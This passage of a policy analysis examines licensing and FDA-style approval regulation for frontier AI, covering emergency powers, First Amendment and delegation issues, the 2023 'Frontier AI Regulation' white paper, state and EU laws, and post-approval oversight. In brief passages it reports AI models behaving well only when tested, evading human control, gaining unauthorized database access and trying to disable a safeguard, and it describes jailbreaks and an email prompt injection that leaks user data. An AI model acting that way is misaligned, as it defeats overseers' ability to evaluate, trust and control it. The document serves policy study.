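The administrator could also act before the President did. Chilson said this power was limited to six months, while Green-Lowe replied that it lapses after two months unless the President approves. Both could be right, if six months is the maximum and two months is the deadline for approval. Even two months is a long time to close an industry on one official's judgment. Zvi defends the emergency powers by arguing that it would be absurd to ask Congress for a new law while a dangerous system is running. That justifies having a power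 to stop, but it leaves open how soon a judge should review its use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require prompt judicial review of emergency interventions.

### Whether the permits are a prior restraint on speech

A *prior restraint* stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterward. US courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" when it came out. The objection is easiest to see with open models, because a developer would need an official's permission before publishing a file.

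Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing law could survive, but they discuss approval regulation in general, not this Act. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier AI development, so neither side of this dispute is neutral.

Mark and Scher begin with whether a model is speech. The best-known precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program and needed a government license to publish it. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that the program was speech and that the license requirement was a prior restraint. An appeals court also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, because the rules gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards, but it withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms,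 which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine and are not read by humans. Critics can answer that the machine's function is to produce language, so regulating the weights regulates what people can say with them. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment likely protects text that people produce with a model, and advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

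Their main argument is that licensing is a milder restraint than a ban on a particular publication. To justify a ban, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts can uphold a permit system on a weaker showing of harm if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

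The Act does poorly on this test. It gives applicants access to the courts and sets a deadline, though the agency might miss it. Its standards are vague, since a panel could refuse a permit over the applicant's reputation without applying any fixed threshold. The applicant also carries most of the burden of proof, because it has to convince officials that its model is safe. Approval regulation generally has this last problem, because requiring developers to show safety first is in tension with requiring the government to justify a refusal. Congress could reconcile the two by making the developer supply the evidence and making the agency prove in court that the evidence warrants a refusal. That would make it harder to refuse a permit in exactly the cases where nobody knows whether a model is safe.

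Mark and Scher also say the safeguards are unnecessary if a court finds that the law is *content-neutral*, meaning that it doesn't single out speech for its subject or viewpoint. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software because the government was regulating what the software did. One decision upheld a requirement that sellers of trading-advice software register with a federal agency. But even for content-neutral permits, the Supreme Court requires standards definite enough for a judge to review, so the reputation score would still be a problem.

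A court might find that a test of whether a model gives instructions for a bioweapon is based on the content of its answers. The government would then have to satisfy *strict scrutiny* by showing a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof of an imminent attack. They expect the comparison to work better for bioweapons than for loss of human control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. A narrow permit law aimed at weapons therefore has a reasonable chance in court, and a better one than the Act, which also covers models simply for being near the frontier.

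Even a law that survived in court could be abused. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that an agency with power to approve AI models would likely punish companies that politicians dislike, and that the danger is greater for products people use to express themselves. But having no statute isn't necessarily safer. The Cato Institute also complained that the administration can already retaliate against AI companies through export controls and supply-chain designations, with few checks, and it urged Congress to pass a law that would bind officials.

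### How much Congress can leave to the agency

The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, but Congress can let an agency fill in the details if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have very rarely found that Congress failed to supply one. Reducing major security risks from AI would probably qualify as one. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Congress can also expressly let an agency define a statute's terms. Under federal pesticide law, for example, an organism can become a "pest" because an official declares it one. By the same logic, the agency could move the boundaries between tiers.

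The *major questions doctrine* is a more serious obstacle. Under it, courts refuse to find a power of great economic or political importance in a vague statute. Mark and Scher conclude that officials could not build a licensing system out of existing laws, so Congress would have to pass a new law. To address the doctrine, the Act declares that Congress intends to delegate this authority and that courts should interpret the Act broadly. This probably helps, but the more broadly a court reads the agency's powers, the less the statute guides their use, which strengthens both the delegation objection and the complaint about vague standards.

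An agency ordinarily can't reissue a rule that Congress has disapproved in substantially the same form. Under the Act, changing one important threshold or consequence by 20% would make it a different rule. Zvi, who supports most of the bill, calls this "clearly shenanigans" and would delete it. If the agency made its definitions or scoring criteria stricter, a court could overturn the change only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A court that found part of the Act unconstitutional would be supposed to amend that part instead of striking it down, although American courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes.

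The drafters included these provisions because agency rulemaking is slow. Mark and Scher regard this slowness as the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation, because a rule can be obsolete by the time it takes effect. But Congress has less drastic remedies. For example, the Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress can authorize an agency to issue a rule first and take public comments afterward.

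The Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower version, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and requires independent auditors to confirm a model's safeguards before the agency issues a deployment permit. It also compensates innocent parties after emergency action. The spending floor would make it easier to argue that the law is narrowly drawn. However, the agency could still demand additional safeguards after a successful audit, so the statute would need to set clear limits on those demands. The group acknowledged in *Model Legislation* (2025) that even this version was "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing.

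## The 2023 academic blueprint for frontier AI regulation

Seven weeks after Altman and Marcus testified to the Senate, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that made a much more detailed case for government oversight of the most capable models. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They did not all endorse every claim, and the paper treated licensing as one option among several.

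"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" covers *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition says "could" because a rule covering only models with proven dangers would apply too late to make anyone look for those dangers. It excludes narrow systems, such as one that identified 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, because more targeted rules can address dangers that developers can foresee.

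"Frontier AI Regulation" suggested a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had used by then, as a simple test of which models to cover. The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 used the same number. But the paper found none of the definitions it considered fully satisfactory. One option was a threshold that would fall over time, by a formula, as training methods improved. The paper also noted that someone could take an openly released model from below the threshold and train it further until it crossed.

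### Three problems

Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but a particular skill can improve abruptly. Researchers had reported this for modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others dispute how sudden the jumps are. Users also find new abilities in models that are already on the market, so the case for oversight doesn't depend much on that dispute. For instance, they discovered that a model solves more problems if they ask it to reason step by step. Customers can also add abilities by training a model on extra data or connecting it to software tools. A test result that was accurate at release can therefore be out of date a year later.

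Once a model is in use, its developer has trouble preventing misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it leaks the user's private data. Many harmful uses also need the same skills as harmless ones, so a model that writes good advertising copy can write good propaganda.

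Capabilities also spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to use. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Even without a leak, competitors commonly matched a new model within a year or two.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular uses, which IBM had recommended to the Senate, would not address some of the worst risks. Such rules can govern a hospital or a bank, but a criminal who gets hold of a model will ignore them. They wanted oversight of models during development, at release and afterward.

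### From voluntary standards to licenses

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed three building blocks. Governments would need safety standards, which experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop together and keep revising. Regulators would need to see what developers are doing, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would also need ways to make developers comply with the standards.

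"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" describes increasingly strict ways to secure compliance. Companies could start with self-regulation and voluntary certification. This is quick, and it trains the auditors and produces the tests that a later law would need. According to the paper, though, it would probably not be enough for frontier models.

A government could next make the standards mandatory and give a supervisory authority the power to enforce them. The authority could demand documents, inspect sites, publicize violations and impose fines. In especially bad cases, it could bar a company from the market. The paper's example is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, ignores explicit instructions from the regulator and causes billions of dollars in damage. That is a high threshold for people worried about catastrophes, since a single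 release could cause one.

The strictest measure is a license requirement, which lets officials check compliance before the risky activity begins. Supervisors in this scheme, by contrast, mostly punish violations after they happen.

### Licensing deployment and licensing development

A *deployment license* would let a company release a new model widely for as long as the company could show that it met the safety standards. A *development license* would apply earlier, when the company builds the model. "Frontier AI Regulation" describes deployment licenses as closer to usual practice in other high-risk industries, but says they might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm.

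One reason to oversee development as well as deployment is that somebody can steal or leak a model before its release, and the safeguards that a deployment license requires would then never apply. Companies also use models internally and have contractors test them before release, so a model can have large effects while it is officially still in development. Some models may never go on sale, because a company could keep one to itself and sell the inventions it produces. Oversight of development would also show officials where the technology was heading, so they could update their rules sooner.

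Development licenses have precedents in other fields. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can fly, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. For AI, the white paper suggested that a development license might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Officials could check these conditions before a model exists because they concern the developer's conduct. For the Responsible Advanced AI Act's training permit, officials must also judge a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

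"Frontier AI Regulation" did not recommend immediate licensing. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger, and it reserved licensing for activities where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. It also recommended that governments invest in standards and tests, hire enough experts to avoid depending on the companies, and limit the burden on smaller developers.

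The evidence of danger is stronger now. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), notes that AI models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. It also says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, so the conditions about testing and expertise are probably further from being met.

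### Four safety standards

The white paper proposed four initial standards that any of the compliance tools could enforce. Most of the work they require happens before release, but each also applies afterward.

| Standard | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Test for dangerous capabilities, and for whether the model reliably does what its developer and users intend | Repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before large updates |
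| Bring in outside experts | Give independent auditors and red-teamers enough access, time and money to test the model | Let them check proposed changes quickly |
| Match the release to the risk | Decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards | Change the safeguards if the risk changes |
| Monitor and respond | Keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly, for example by not publishing the weights too early | Collect incident reports, follow new techniques for enhancing models, and withdraw the model if necessary |

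Under the third standard, an assessment could have four outcomes. If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions. If there appears to be no severe risk but real uncertainty remains, the developer restricts who can get the weights and monitors the model closely for perhaps 12 months. If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer checks customers' identities, limits fine-tuning or prohibits certain applications. If the developer can't control a severe risk, it keeps the model secure and unreleased, and considers deleting it.

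The uncertain case works somewhat like accelerated approval for drugs, except that the FDA decides which drugs qualify. The white paper left open which agency, if any, would make the equivalent decision for AI, and how much evidence would be needed to move a model from one category to another.

### Objections to licensing, and replies

Soon after the May 2023 hearing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) also opposed it in June, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Both pieces came out before the white paper, whose contributors discussed some of the same concerns. The Stanford scholars Guha, Lawrence and colleagues later compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI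 Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, and found serious problems with all four.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could enforce a licensing rule, because malicious developers would ignore it and training keeps getting cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 processors over 60 days. At the highest rental price they quote, the cost would have been about $2.3 million, which many organizations can still afford. To catch everyone capable of training such a model, governments would need intrusive surveillance of data centers and unprecedented international cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan say licensing would provide a few years' delay at most.

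This is a strong argument against trying to prevent any particular capability from spreading permanently. It is a weaker argument against licensing frontier models, because Falcon was well behind GPT-4, and the most capable model at any given time remains expensive to train. Licensing that model would give officials a chance to find a new danger while only a few companies could reproduce the model. A delay of a few years may also be useful if people use it to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues recommend, for instance, that companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. They concede that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

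Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Koonin's 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution argues that no country can constrain frontier development alone, because researchers publish their knowledge and anyone can buy computing power. The white paper proposes regulating the models that people inside a country may use, so that a company can't escape the rules by moving abroad. That works on a company that wants American customers, but not on a foreign military or someone who steals a model.

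Thierer and Chilson object that leading companies would help write the rules and then profit as the rules raise their rivals' costs. Kapoor and Narayanan add that dependence on a few models is a security risk, because a flaw in one could expose thousands of apps. They think outsiders find and fix flaws better when models are open. Anderljung and colleagues also regard open release as a public good, but would delay it for dangerous models, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has a patch. Their caution seems right for models that could help with weapons, since nobody can patch or recall published weights.

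The complaint that licensing would entrench incumbents is in tension with the complaint that nobody could enforce it. Both could be true if honest small developers obeyed the law while dishonest ones evaded it, but a poorly enforced rule would also give incumbents less protection. The burden on small developers depends largely on the threshold for requiring a license. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably also pay for a license application, but a fixed threshold would eventually cover much smaller developers. The white paper suggests subsidies for small companies and separate powers against abuses of market dominance.

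Thierer and Chilson also share Senator Hawley's worry about *regulatory capture*. They consider the risk greatest for agencies that regulate a single industry, because both the agency and the industry dislike disruption. Anderljung and colleagues accept the risk and suggest waiting periods before officials can take industry jobs, rotating staff, and involving many interest groups in writing the rules. These measures would help, but they don't remove the dependence on industry expertise. The white paper itself illustrates this dependence, since at least eight of its 24 contributors listed an affiliation with an AI developer or its research arm.

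Thierer and Chilson also doubt that a new agency would have any distinctive expertise, because AI is used in every industry and existing agencies already know those industries. This objection applies more to the broad Blumenthal–Hawley framework than to a body that tests only frontier models for a few extreme dangers.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty, which Guha and colleagues raise, is that officials would have to set a standard for a product with no particular purpose. A crash test works because it imitates common road accidents. Nobody can list all the ways people will use a general-purpose model, so nobody can design a test that imitates them. Thierer and Chilson add that auditing an algorithm is inherently subjective because it involves trade-offs between values, such as privacy and accuracy, that have no scientifically correct answer.

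The white paper's approach avoids part of this problem because testers would measure only how much a model adds to the risk of severe harm, much like the baseline comparison in the Romney bill, and they can try to do that without ranking every social value. But the white paper acknowledges that the tests were immature and that a model may behave differently in testing than in use. If a regulator relied on such tests to grant licenses, the public might take a license as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Requiring further tests after release reduces this danger, but only for problems that show up before they do serious damage.

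Finally, licensing could slow innovation. Thierer and Chilson point out that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before anyone finished it, and each required signature would give opponents another chance to cause delay. Anderljung and colleagues reply that their rules would cover only a small subset of models, and that a disaster could set the industry back by provoking a backlash. Making the underlying models safer could also let small companies build products on them with more confidence. Anderljung and colleagues ask for a light reassessment before large updates, but they don't define "large", and a strict definition would bring back the delay.

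### What had become law by late 2026

Guha and colleagues recommended reporting of harmful incidents and government oversight of private auditors, and advised against a new super-agency. American legislators have so far stayed closer to that advice than to licensing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

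In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broad bill, SB 1047. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and the state is now implementing it. Singer and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check the claims. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature removed the attorney general's proposed power to revise the law's definitions, so officials can only recommend changes. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, considered narrowing the bill a mistake. California has since adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI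 audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers that have at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and officials don't use it to judge whether a model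 is safe.

The law addresses some of the reasons for regulating development. Large developers must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, or if it fits another part of the definition. Officials might therefore not learn of a theft until someone had used the stolen model to hurt people. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and write rules. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DWT warns that the federal government could challenge both states' laws,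 because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

The European Union's AI Act goes further after release. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the EU's 2024 timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict or recall a model, but developers do not need its approval to release one.

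Laws of this kind work only if officials check what companies tell them. Guha and colleagues point to clinical trials, whose sponsors must report results to a federal database. In one sample, almost 55% of trials had violated the reporting rules. The possible penalties were thousands of dollars a day, but federal officials had been reluctant to punish violators.

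## Applying drug approval to frontier models

California and New York require frontier developers to disclose how they assess their models, but officials there don't use the results to decide whether a company may release a model. Under drug law, regulators do use test results to decide whether a drug may be sold. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA differs from agencies that merely make it harder to enter a market because it both requires testing and can refuse approval.

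### Why a veto makes a firm test more

Without reliable trial results, FDA officials would have to guess whether to approve a drug, so they write rules for how companies run trials. Their power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to follow those rules. If officials couldn't refuse, a company could run the required trial, ignore a bad result and start selling the drug.

An invented example shows the effect on a company's decisions. Suppose a developer expects to earn $500 million from a new model. The model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, which would do $2 billion of damage to other people but cost the developer only $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers. A $30 million test would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost another $150 million.

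If nobody can block the release, the developer has no financial reason to run the test, because even if it found the flaw, it would rather lose $100 million than spend $150 million on the repair. A law that required the test but left the decision to the developer would raise its costs without changing what it released. Under a veto, the developer can't earn the $500 million unless it runs the test and repairs any flaw, so it does both. On average, it spends $45 million and prevents $200 million of damage to other people.

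But if the chance of a flaw were only 1%, the same rule would cost $31.5 million on average and prevent $20 million of damage. A veto leads to more testing, which may or may not be worth its price. Carpenter (2024) adds in an early draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that this depends on how far test results are a public good. A trial that reveals how one drug harms the liver can help other companies avoid the same mistake. Similarly, a test that reveals a new kind of deception in one AI model could help every developer if the regulator shares the finding.

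Companies that need future approvals also have a reason to behave well, since a good reputation with the regulator can make the next approval faster and more likely. This incentive might be even stronger for AI developers than for drug companies, because a model loses much of its value when a better one comes out. It would be weaker for a startup about to run out of money, or for a company that expected its next model to put it so far ahead that later approvals hardly mattered.

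### How well frontier AI meets the conditions

Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make drug approval workable, beginning with an identifiable product. Patients who take a drug all take the same molecule, so the FDA can estimate its risk by combining data from thousands of them. Customers can modify an AI model, so an incident involving one customer's version may reveal little about another's. A model can also be dangerous earlier than a drug, because a thief could start using an unreleased model immediately, while few people would steal a failed drug.

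The firms to regulate are easier to identify than the product, because only a few companies create frontier models. The rising cost of training may keep that number small, although more efficient methods could let smaller organizations in. But other companies often build products on these models and offer them to the public. They might add safeguards or weaken them, so a regulator may want to approve their decisions too. These companies are poor candidates for running the tests because they usually have less expertise than the developer and can't see its confidential information.

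Drug regulators can also measure the risks they care about. For example, they have decades of statistics on how often drugs cause liver damage and how severe it is. With frontier AI, officials may be able to name a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, and there may be disasters that nobody has thought of. Red-teamers mostly test for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

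In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell also worried that training might teach models to behave well only when tested. Tests in 2026 showed that models often recognize when they are being evaluated, which makes good behavior during evaluations weaker evidence for approval. Researchers can partly address this by studying a model's internal workings or observing it in realistic settings. Drug regulators never needed similar methods, because a drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as in a pharmacy.

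The fourth condition is that officials can see the testing. A company can hardly hide a clinical trial, because the trial involves hospitals, patients and outside scientists and must be registered before it begins. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers and keep bad results to itself. Even in medicine, companies leave many important trials unreported, so an AI regulator would probably need its own access to the model and the developer's records.

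Officials must also be able to see the development itself. Large training runs are fairly easy to notice, at least for data center operators, because they use so much computing power and electricity. It is much harder to notice someone modifying a finished model with little computing power, or a company using a model internally. American officials also can see little of what is developed abroad. This matters more for AI than for drugs, because people could use a foreign model to attack computers anywhere, while a dangerous drug sold only in another country does most of its harm there.

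The last condition is an industry whose structure helps the regulator. Insurers usually won't pay for an unapproved drug, and doctors have a professional duty to their patients. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes these groups as a second line of defense when the FDA's review is too lax. No comparable profession stands between AI products and the public. The buyer of an AI system may even have interests opposed to those of the people it affects, as when an employer uses one to screen job applicants. Having only a few large developers makes supervision easier, but critics of licensing fear that concentration.

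Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not exist yet. They see enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk as the largest obstacles, but they don't think these are permanent. A 1906 law let federal officials remove drugs from the market but not require approval before sale. Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics were improving. AI regulators could likewise begin with reporting rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this plan is dangerous because regulators may end up learning from an accident that society can't easily recover from.

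The AI Now Institute would apply the FDA's methods to particular uses of AI. Officials can ask whether a system for reading X-rays is safe and works, which avoids having to test a product with no particular purpose. The institute thinks regulators have paid too little attention to whether AI products work, since officials can't weigh a risk against a benefit that no one has demonstrated. This is a good argument for reviewing medical or financial products separately. Such reviews would do little about criminals, and Anderljung and colleagues made the same point about rules for particular uses.

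### Two designs for an approval system

Stein and Dunlop's *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, adapts the FDA's rules for its riskiest class of medical devices and draws on interviews with 20 experts. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) borrows more from the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves new types of aircraft. Its hypothetical regulator, a Federal AI Administration inside the Energy Department, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

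| | Ada Lovelace Institute | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The developer notifies the regulator but doesn't need permission | The developer needs a Training Authorization |
| Before release | The regulator approves the model | The regulator certifies the model for a stated setting, which may be internal use |
| Before a high-risk use | The regulator for that industry gives a second approval | No separate approval |
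| After approval | Reports of incidents and near misses, a complaints system, audits when concerns arise, and a duty to restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model | Limits on deployment, continuing safety and security measures, and possible recall |

Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan, a developer would support its application with its own tests and an outside audit. It might also try the model with a small group of users under official observation. Approvals could begin before anyone had agreed on a passing score. Officials would rely at first on disclosure and exploratory evidence, then set firmer thresholds as tests improved. The system could therefore start sooner, but early applicants would face vague standards like those that make the Responsible Advanced AI Act vulnerable in court. The plan also leaves open whether to require approval for all general-purpose models or only the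 most consequential ones.

The industry-level approval covers dangers that depend on how people use a model. If a power company wanted to use an approved model to help run the grid, the energy regulator would still have to approve that use. The regulator could rely on the earlier review and concentrate on what might go wrong in a power system.

Under Salvador's process, a developer applying to train a model first predicts how well it will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. Officials use the predictions to decide how much security the data center needs. A developer that overestimates performance has to pay for unnecessary safeguards, and one that underestimates it may have to stop training. For example, a review board could order a pause if a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly. This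 gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, which the Responsible Advanced AI Act's training permit also needed, but it doesn't improve their ability to forecast.

While the model trains, officials write a list of requirements for it, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one. The FAA does this for aircraft in great detail, down to how steeply a two-engine plane must be able to climb once it is 400 feet above the runway. The agency adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32. AI regulators don't have a comparable set of rules to start from, and *Certified Safe* doesn't supply one. Salvador warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety if they miss something important.

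After training, the developer runs the experiments, and officials repeat a sample of them without revealing beforehand which ones. The officials have full access to the model and can add their own private tests. This would produce better evidence than the Romney bill, under which developers would test their own models. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval in a more limited setting.

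### Weak enforcement after approval

Both designs depend on duties that continue after approval, an area where drug regulation has performed poorly. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power peaks just before a drug enters the market and drops significantly afterward. A company waiting for approval wants to finish its studies quickly, but once it is selling the drug, another study costs money and may reveal a reason to stop selling it.

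Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The agency had asked for 85 further studies. By 2013, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%, and submitted another eight studies for review. They had not submitted finished studies for the other 51, or 60%. Some of those may have had later deadlines, and one year's approvals can't represent the whole system. But Carpenter and Ezell also cite research as recent as 2018 to support their statement that companies never start, finish or fully report many such studies.

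Five years would be far too long for AI, because a developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. An AI regulator would need deadlines of weeks or months. It could also refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had finished the required studies of the last one. This would restore some of the leverage that regulators lose at approval. Congress moved in this direction for drugs in 2022, when it allowed the FDA to require that a follow-up trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

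A different problem with incident reporting is that companies may not know, or may claim not to know, what they have to report. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends clear indicators, with penalties for failing to report and some flexibility for unforeseen harms. British regulators of medical software publish examples of indirect harms for companies to look out for. An AI regulator could do the same and include near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to disable a safeguard.

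### Why officials can recall a drug but not a model's weights

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. It had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the shipments, and *Certified Safe* reports that they retrieved all 234 gallons that remained. The work was slow, but nobody could drink from a seized bottle, and the supply could only shrink because production had stopped.

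A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can recall it faster than that. Customers send requests over the internet and never hold the weights, so the company can cut off access for everyone at once. It can also block one dangerous use and leave the others available. *Certified Safe* compares AI recalls to the FAA's grounding of Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024, and the comparison is reasonable for a model on a company's servers. If hospitals and businesses had come to depend on the model, deciding to recall it would be harder than carrying out the recall.

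Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a recall no longer works. Anyone who downloads them effectively has everything the developer got from training the model, and can make perfect copies at almost no cost. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host models to remove dangerous ones. That would make a model harder to find, but copies would remain on private computers, and people could share them under other names or after further training. Theft of the weights creates the same problem, which is why Salvador wants officials to check security before training begins.

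A regulator should ask for more evidence before it approves the publication of weights than before it approves access through a company's servers. Accelerated approval for drugs makes sense partly because the FDA can reverse it. With published weights, officials could discover a mistake and be unable to correct it. The case for caution is weaker when equally capable models are already public, because publishing one more may add little danger.

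### The cost of delay

Critics argue that approval makes people wait for useful products and discourages companies from developing them. When the FDA takes an extra year to approve a drug that works, some patients die who would have lived. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because people can often identify the victims of a bad drug but not the patients killed by a delay. Delaying an AI model could also lead to deaths, for example by holding back medical research. It could even make people less safe from attacks, because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers, and a foreign competitor may not have to wait.

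Defenders of approval can point to thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The Ada Lovelace Institute says 20,000 children worldwide were born with deformities. *Certified Safe* cites 17 affected births in the United States, where the FDA had refused to approve the drug. The AI Now Institute says that before the FDA existed, nobody knew much about how drugs worked, because companies had little reason to find out. On this view, the delay before approval has some benefit, because the tests produce knowledge that doctors and other companies can use.

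Salvador proposes reducing delays by doing more of the work in parallel. Drug trials take years partly because each phase depends on the results of the one before. Training a frontier model takes months, and officials and developers could use that time to agree on the requirements and plan the tests. Developers could then submit each result as soon as they had it. The high compute threshold would also keep the number of applications small. These measures would shorten the wait for approval but not eliminate it, because some tests require the finished model. They would also help less if many more models crossed the threshold.

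Regulators could further reduce the downsides of requiring approval by letting some people use a model before everyone else. The FDA allows a limited number of patients to take an experimental drug in a trial, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a similar staged release for AI, starting with vetted researchers. For example, a regulator could let security teams use a powerful hacking model to repair their own systems while it decided whether to allow public release. Any harm would probably be smaller than under a general release, though even a small group could leak the weights if it had access to them.

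The objection that approval causes delay is strongest against a regulator applying the same lengthy review to every model. It is weaker against a review focused on severe and irreversible harms, because waiting a few months for a useful product is usually a smaller loss than being unable to withdraw a dangerous one. Even so, if a developer replaced its model every month, a two-week review would take up about half the life of each version.

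## How the FDA approves changes in advance, and whether frontier models could be treated the same way

An approved drug stays the same molecule for as long as the company sells it, but AI software keeps changing as its makers fix bugs, retrain it on new data and connect it to new equipment. If a regulator has to approve every update, users wait for improvements that already exist, but if it reviews none, its original approval soon covers a product that nobody outside the company has examined.

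The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices, a legal category that includes software for diagnosing or treating disease. A device maker ordinarily needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in what the device is for. The maker can instead describe future changes, and the tests they must pass, in a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without applying again, much as reactor operators can make some changes without asking the NRC.

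### The law and the guidance

The FDA proposed such plans for AI in 2019, and in December 2022 Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code *§ 360e–4*). The FDA explained in a webinar that the section applies to every type of device. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't sell a flawed device on the promise that an update will repair it.

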